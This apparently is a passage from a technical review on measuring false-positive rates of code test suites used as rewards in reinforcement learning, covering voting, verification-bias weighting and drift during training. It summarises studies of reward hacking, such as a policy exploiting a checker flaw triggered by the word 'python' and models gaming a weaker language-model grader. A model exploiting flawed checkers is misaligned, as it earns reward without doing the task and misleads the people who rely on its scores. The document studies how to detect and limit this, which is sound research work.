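Another way to label programs without official tests is to run many of them on the same inputs and take the most common output as correct. This fails when several programs share a mistake. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem: six make the same mistake, three are correct, and one is wrong in some other way. The method labels the six as correct and the other four as wrong.

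A perfect test suite would reject all seven wrong programs and accept the three correct ones. Under the vote's labels, it would appear to accept three of four wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 75%, and to reject all six correct ones.

Ron and colleagues found that, with coding agents, voting does better on average than a single program. But Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement in reliability that it would give if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when the programs came from a single model. Adding more programs from the same source is therefore a poor way to improve the labels.

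Xie and colleagues compared votes by model-written programs with votes by human-written ones. On CF-fresh, the expected output came from three human programs that the judge had accepted. For 15 of 1,795 test inputs, more model-written programs agreed on a different answer, and in all 15 cases they concluded that the human programs were right.

Human agreement isn't always reliable either, as the 123 withdrawn findings on one AtCoder problem show. On another problem, a model wrote a solution to check the findings, but it was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong submissions. A brute-force solution exposed the mistake. Brute force is a useful tiebreaker because it tries every possibility and so avoids the clever steps where faster programs go wrong. However, it works only on small inputs and can still be based on a misreading of the problem.

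### Labelling only part of a pool

Missing labels can also distort a rate. In the Codeforces half of the comparison described earlier, HardTests has labels for 5% of the programs on which the test suites agreed and 50% of those on which they conflicted, and it doesn't mention correcting for this difference.

To illustrate the correction, suppose suite A accepts 80 of 1,000 wrong programs, a true rate of 8%. The sample below has the number of programs we would expect on average.

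| | Wrong programs | Accepted by suite A | Labelled | Labelled and accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites agree | 900 | 20 | 45 | 1 | 20 |
| Suites conflict | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 95 | 31 | |

Without a correction, the measured rate is 31/95, or about 33%. To correct it, we weight each labelled program by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a program with a 5% chance counts as 20 programs and one with a 50% chance counts as two. The corrected estimate is (1 × 20 + 30 × 2)/(45 × 20 + 50 × 2) = 80/1,000, which is 8% again.

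Unequal sampling also exaggerates the gap between suites, as it probably did for HardTests and TACO. Suppose both suites accept 20 wrong programs, suite A alone accepts another 60, and suite B alone accepts another 20. Suite A then accepts twice as many wrong programs as suite B (80 compared with 40), but in the unweighted sample it accepts 2.8 times as many (31 compared with 11).

Precision and recall can change just as much. Suppose the pool also has 1,000 correct programs. The suites agree on 900 of them, all of which A accepts, and conflict on the other 100, of which A accepts 70. A's recall is 97% and its precision 92%, but an unweighted sample would give 84% and 72%. If He and colleagues didn't reweight, their Codeforces results may make all three suites look worse than they are.

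Labelling more of the disputed programs still makes sense for comparing suites, because the suites disagree only on those programs. However, the unweighted results are not rates for the whole pool.

Labeling only the disputed programs and trusting the suites on the rest would also be a mistake, because the 20 wrong programs that every suite accepts would count as correct. A's measured rate would then be 60/980, or 6.1%.

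### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the patients who test positive makes a test look too good at finding disease, because the missed cases are not counted. The HardTests sampling has the opposite effect in the example above because it favours disputed programs, where suite A makes more of its mistakes.

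According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies that share to the unverified patients. This is valid if verified and unverified patients with the same result are equally likely to have the disease. That condition can fail when doctors also consider symptoms in deciding whom to verify, but it holds when patients with the same result are chosen at random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests, which would suit three test suites.

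With three suites, each program has one of eight patterns of acceptance and rejection, and it would be better to treat these separately than to divide programs only by whether the suites agree. A program that all three reject can't be a false positive for any of them, so labelling it helps only to count the wrong programs and measure recall. A program that all three accept might be a false positive for every one. A team mainly interested in the false-positive rate should therefore label more of the programs that every suite accepts.

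The correction doesn't remove the uncertainty of a small sample. The prostate study's full title adds that the methods are inadequate "when there are few false negatives". These are missed cases of disease, and they correspond to a suite's false positives. The example has the same weakness because its sample contains only one accepted wrong program from the group where the suites agree, and that program represents 20. Another sample drawn the same way would have about a 35% chance of containing none, which would lower the estimate to about 6%. With two, the estimate would be about 10%. The margin of error is about four percentage points around a true rate of 8%.

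The HardTests results for AtCoder need no weights, because official tests labelled every program. If the team recorded which Codeforces programs came from disputed problems, it could correct the Codeforces results without submitting anything new.

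## Whether the measured rate holds for a model in training

Suppose a suite accepts 5% of the wrong programs in a fixed pool. During reinforcement learning it will accept about 5% of the wrong programs by the policy, the model in training, if three premises hold:

- The policy's errors resemble the pool's when training starts.
- They stay similar as training proceeds.
- The policy doesn't learn to produce the errors that the suite misses.

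The HardTests pool may not have resembled the policy even at the start of training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which wrote none of the pool's programs and sampled at a higher temperature than the models that did. It also reasons at length before answering, and they allowed it 24,000 tokens per response. A pool sampled from the policy itself would satisfy the first premise, but not necessarily the other two.

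### How rewarding false positives raises their share

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a standard result about a common training objective, which rewards accepted answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, every accepted answer to a question has become more likely by the same factor relative to every rejected one. This factor is the same for correct programs and false positives because both earn the full reward.

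In an invented example, 20% of the policy's programs for a problem are correct. The test suite accepts all of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. Each update multiplies every accepted program's share of the policy's output by 1.5, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

| Updates | Correct | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and rejected | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
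| 0 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% | 10.0% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 53.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 45.8% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 27.4% | 4.3% | 86.5% | 71.4% |

If *f* is the rate before an update and *k* the factor, the rate afterwards is *kf*/(*kf* + 1 − *f*).

Under this model, the rate rises because training makes the rejected wrong programs rarer, even though the suite stays the same and the policy learns no new mistakes. A rate measured on a fixed pool therefore can't stay accurate, even if the pool matched the policy perfectly at the start. Precision on any one problem stays constant.

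Precision can still fall when we combine problems, even if it stays the same for each one. Suppose the suite accepts 80 of 100 programs for one problem, all of them correct, and 10 of 100 for another, half of them wrong. Wrong programs make up 5 of the 90 accepted, or 5.6%. If training continues until every program passes, and half of those for the second problem are still wrong, wrong programs make up 50 of the 200 accepted, or 25%.

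### A measurement during training

The closest measurement for a real test suite comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The training method, GRPO, draws a group of programs for each task and compares each program's reward with the group's average. Some runs used MBPP's own tests, about three per task. The others used roughly 105 extra tests per task from the EvalPlus project's MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

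A false positive here is a program that passes MBPP's tests but fails the extra ones. In the runs with MBPP's tests, false positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs early in the 400 steps and 15.2% at the end, a change well within the noise.

Zhang had also drawn 16 programs per task from the untrained model. About 15.3% of those that passed MBPP's tests were false positives, so this small pool predicted the overall level well. It also predicted which tasks would have more false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. During training, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 tasks where the pool had contained any, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

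Training seems to have selected errors the models already made, as in the calculation above. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among false positives from the untrained models as among false positives from training.

But Zhang's 15% is a share of accepted programs, or one minus precision. Let *a* be the share of all programs that the suite accepts and *q* the wrong share of those. If every rejected program is wrong,

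**False-positive rate = aq/(aq + 1 − a)**

With *q* fixed at 15%, the false-positive rate is 13.0% when the suite accepts half of all programs and 18.4% when it accepts 60%. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps. They came to write correct programs more often while *q* showed no clear trend, so the false-positive rate on their programs probably rose, although Zhang doesn't report it.

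These runs are a weak test of whether errors stay similar. The models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and in the main runs their scores on unseen MBPP tasks rose by less than three points, so their errors had little opportunity to change. For one of the two models trained for 800 steps, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

### When the same mistake passes on many problems

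Li, Pandey and Chen also tested how training on one question affects the answers to others. They trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate was fixed. They varied only how many questions shared a wrong answer.

Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the proportion fell to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer, but rose to an average of 16.0% when all 64 questions had the same one. In the latter case, it ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and with a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

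The model uses the same parameters for every question, so when the checker rejects an answer to one question, the model also becomes less likely to give that answer to other questions. A mistake therefore disappears if only one question's checker accepts it, but is not suppressed this way if every checker accepts it. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own parameters, the number of questions sharing an answer made almost no difference.

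The slow program is probably the closest equivalent in programming contests. A suite with only small inputs accepts brute-force solutions to most problems, so a policy could learn to write them as a habit. An edge case that one problem's tests miss is more like the isolated wrong answer. If the analogy holds, two suites with the same false-positive rate could affect training quite differently. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

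Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and likewise concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they describe, the word "python" triggered a flaw in the checker, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not do this damage. A pool of ordinary attempts might contain very few answers that trigger such a flaw, in which case the measured rate would give little warning. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed samples understate the danger, but say that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

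The damage can also take time to appear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, using either a weaker or a stronger language model as the grader. With the weaker grader, performance on an independent benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint. Language-model graders have different weaknesses from test suites, but a short training run using a test suite could miss a similar decline.

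### The HardTests and CodeContests+ training runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with HardTests and once with TACO's tests. From each run, they took the checkpoint with the best validation reward in the first 100 steps and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved within ten attempts (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
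| Trained with TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The pass@1 gain with HardTests is equivalent to one problem out of 105. The pass@10 result is stronger, since the model solved 68 problems with HardTests and 60 with TACO, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of the noise in pass@1. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own programs, one for each of 4,989 problems. Pass@1 was 36.00% after training on programs that HardTests accepted, 34.00% after training on programs it rejected, and 32.75% after training on a random mix. The mix should have scored between the other two but scored below both, so a gap of two points could easily be chance.

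Even if the advantage of HardTests is real, it may not come from fewer false positives. On GPT-4o's programs, recall averaged 96.5% for HardTests and 75.4% for TACO. If the figures are similar for Qwen3-4B, TACO's tests withheld the reward from about a quarter of the model's correct programs, which would impair learning even if the tests accepted no wrong ones.

The small LiveCodeBench gains from training with CodeContests+, described earlier, have the same problem, because the original CodeContests tests reject so many correct programs. When all programs in a group fail, GRPO provides no training signal, and DAPO, the variant Wang and colleagues used, discards the group. The new tests may have helped mainly by making more problems usable for training.

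### Experiments that change only the false positives

Zhang's comparison doesn't isolate false positives either, because the extra tests also reject some correct programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the main runs confirmed only 47.6% as wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. On unseen tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained with MBPP's, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. At this scale, MBPP's weaker tests did little harm overall, but the extra tests' mistaken rejections may have hidden part of that harm.

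Other researchers control the errors by adding them artificially. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping some of the trusted verdicts. Gupta and Joshi summarise one comparison in which recall minus the false-positive rate was always 0.3. The model solved 14.6% of problems when most errors were false positives, 16.0% when most were false negatives, and 20.8% with no errors. False positives therefore seem to do somewhat more harm than false negatives, at least when errors are this common.

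Random flips tend to average out, but a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the policy can be rewarded for it repeatedly. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also used random errors in training, mostly with equal rates of false positives and false negatives, and acknowledges that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

HardTests could be used for a better experiment, with one training run on the full suite and another on only its small LLMGen inputs. Average recall would barely change, since on GPT-4o's programs it is 96.5% for the full suite and 97.7% for the small inputs. On the hardest AtCoder problems, however, the small inputs accepted nearly six times as many of GPT-4o's wrong programs as the full suite did. HardTests doesn't report such an experiment.

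The tests from *CodeHacker* would also be suitable, because adding them to CodeContests+ greatly reduced false positives on human submissions and left recall almost unchanged. The paper reports that training with its tests improved LiveCodeBench results.

### Ageing pools

Replacing the 2024 models behind the HardTests pool with newer ones is difficult because strong models write few wrong programs for easy problems. The model that Wang and colleagues trained with CodeContests+ solved 96.5% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and 34.0% of its hard ones per attempt. Collecting 1,000 of its wrong programs would take about 29,000 attempts at the easy problems but about 1,500 at the hard ones. A 2026 model would presumably need even more attempts on older problems, and its pool would consist mostly of errors on hard problems unless the team sampled more from the easy ones.

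Those errors may also be harder to catch, just as GPT-4o's were harder to catch than the Qwen models'. The closest evidence from 2026 models concerns judges that read code without running it. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that had passed MBPP's tests. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model's programs but only 0.62 on its own. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the scores were 0.79 and 0.64.

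When the two judges swapped programs, all the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, so neither judge was clearly worse at reading its own code. The newer models' false positives seem harder to recognise. But all these programs had already passed the tests, so the scores don't show how many of the newer models' wrong programs a suite would accept.

### Refreshing the pool

A team can keep its pool current by adding programs from recent checkpoints, since training already produces these programs and runs the suite on them. In the HardTests run, the policy wrote 32 programs for each problem, so if the batch size of 32 refers to problems, each step produced 1,024 programs.

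Labelling programs is the main burden of refreshing the measurement. If official tests could label every program quickly, the team would already use them for the reward, so refreshing matters most when labelling is slow or expensive.

If recall is close to 100%, the team can use the formula for *a* and *q* and label only a sample of accepted programs to estimate *q*, since the training log already gives *a*. To reliably detect a rise in *q* from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 labelled programs at each of two checkpoints, and more if many came from the same problems. It should also label a few rejected programs to check whether the suite has started to reject correct ones. Between these checks, a rising acceptance rate is a warning that requires no labelling, because the false-positive rate rises with it unless *q* falls.

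Refreshing the sample can also show which problems have weak tests. In Zhang's study, programs from training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that had shown none in the original sample of 16 programs per task. The overall share of false positives hardly changed. The false positives were concentrated on a few tasks, and repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of them, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

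Even automatic labels may need extensive checking. Zhang's first review classed 68.8% of the rewarded false positives as truly wrong, but further rounds found more faults in the extra tests and lowered the figure to 47.6%.

The same labels might also help correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes using correctness labels for some of the model's responses to adjust the training updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced wrong answers that were rewarded and increased correct answers. If a team instead uses the labelled programs to write better tests, it has to measure the new suite on other programs, such as those from a later checkpoint.
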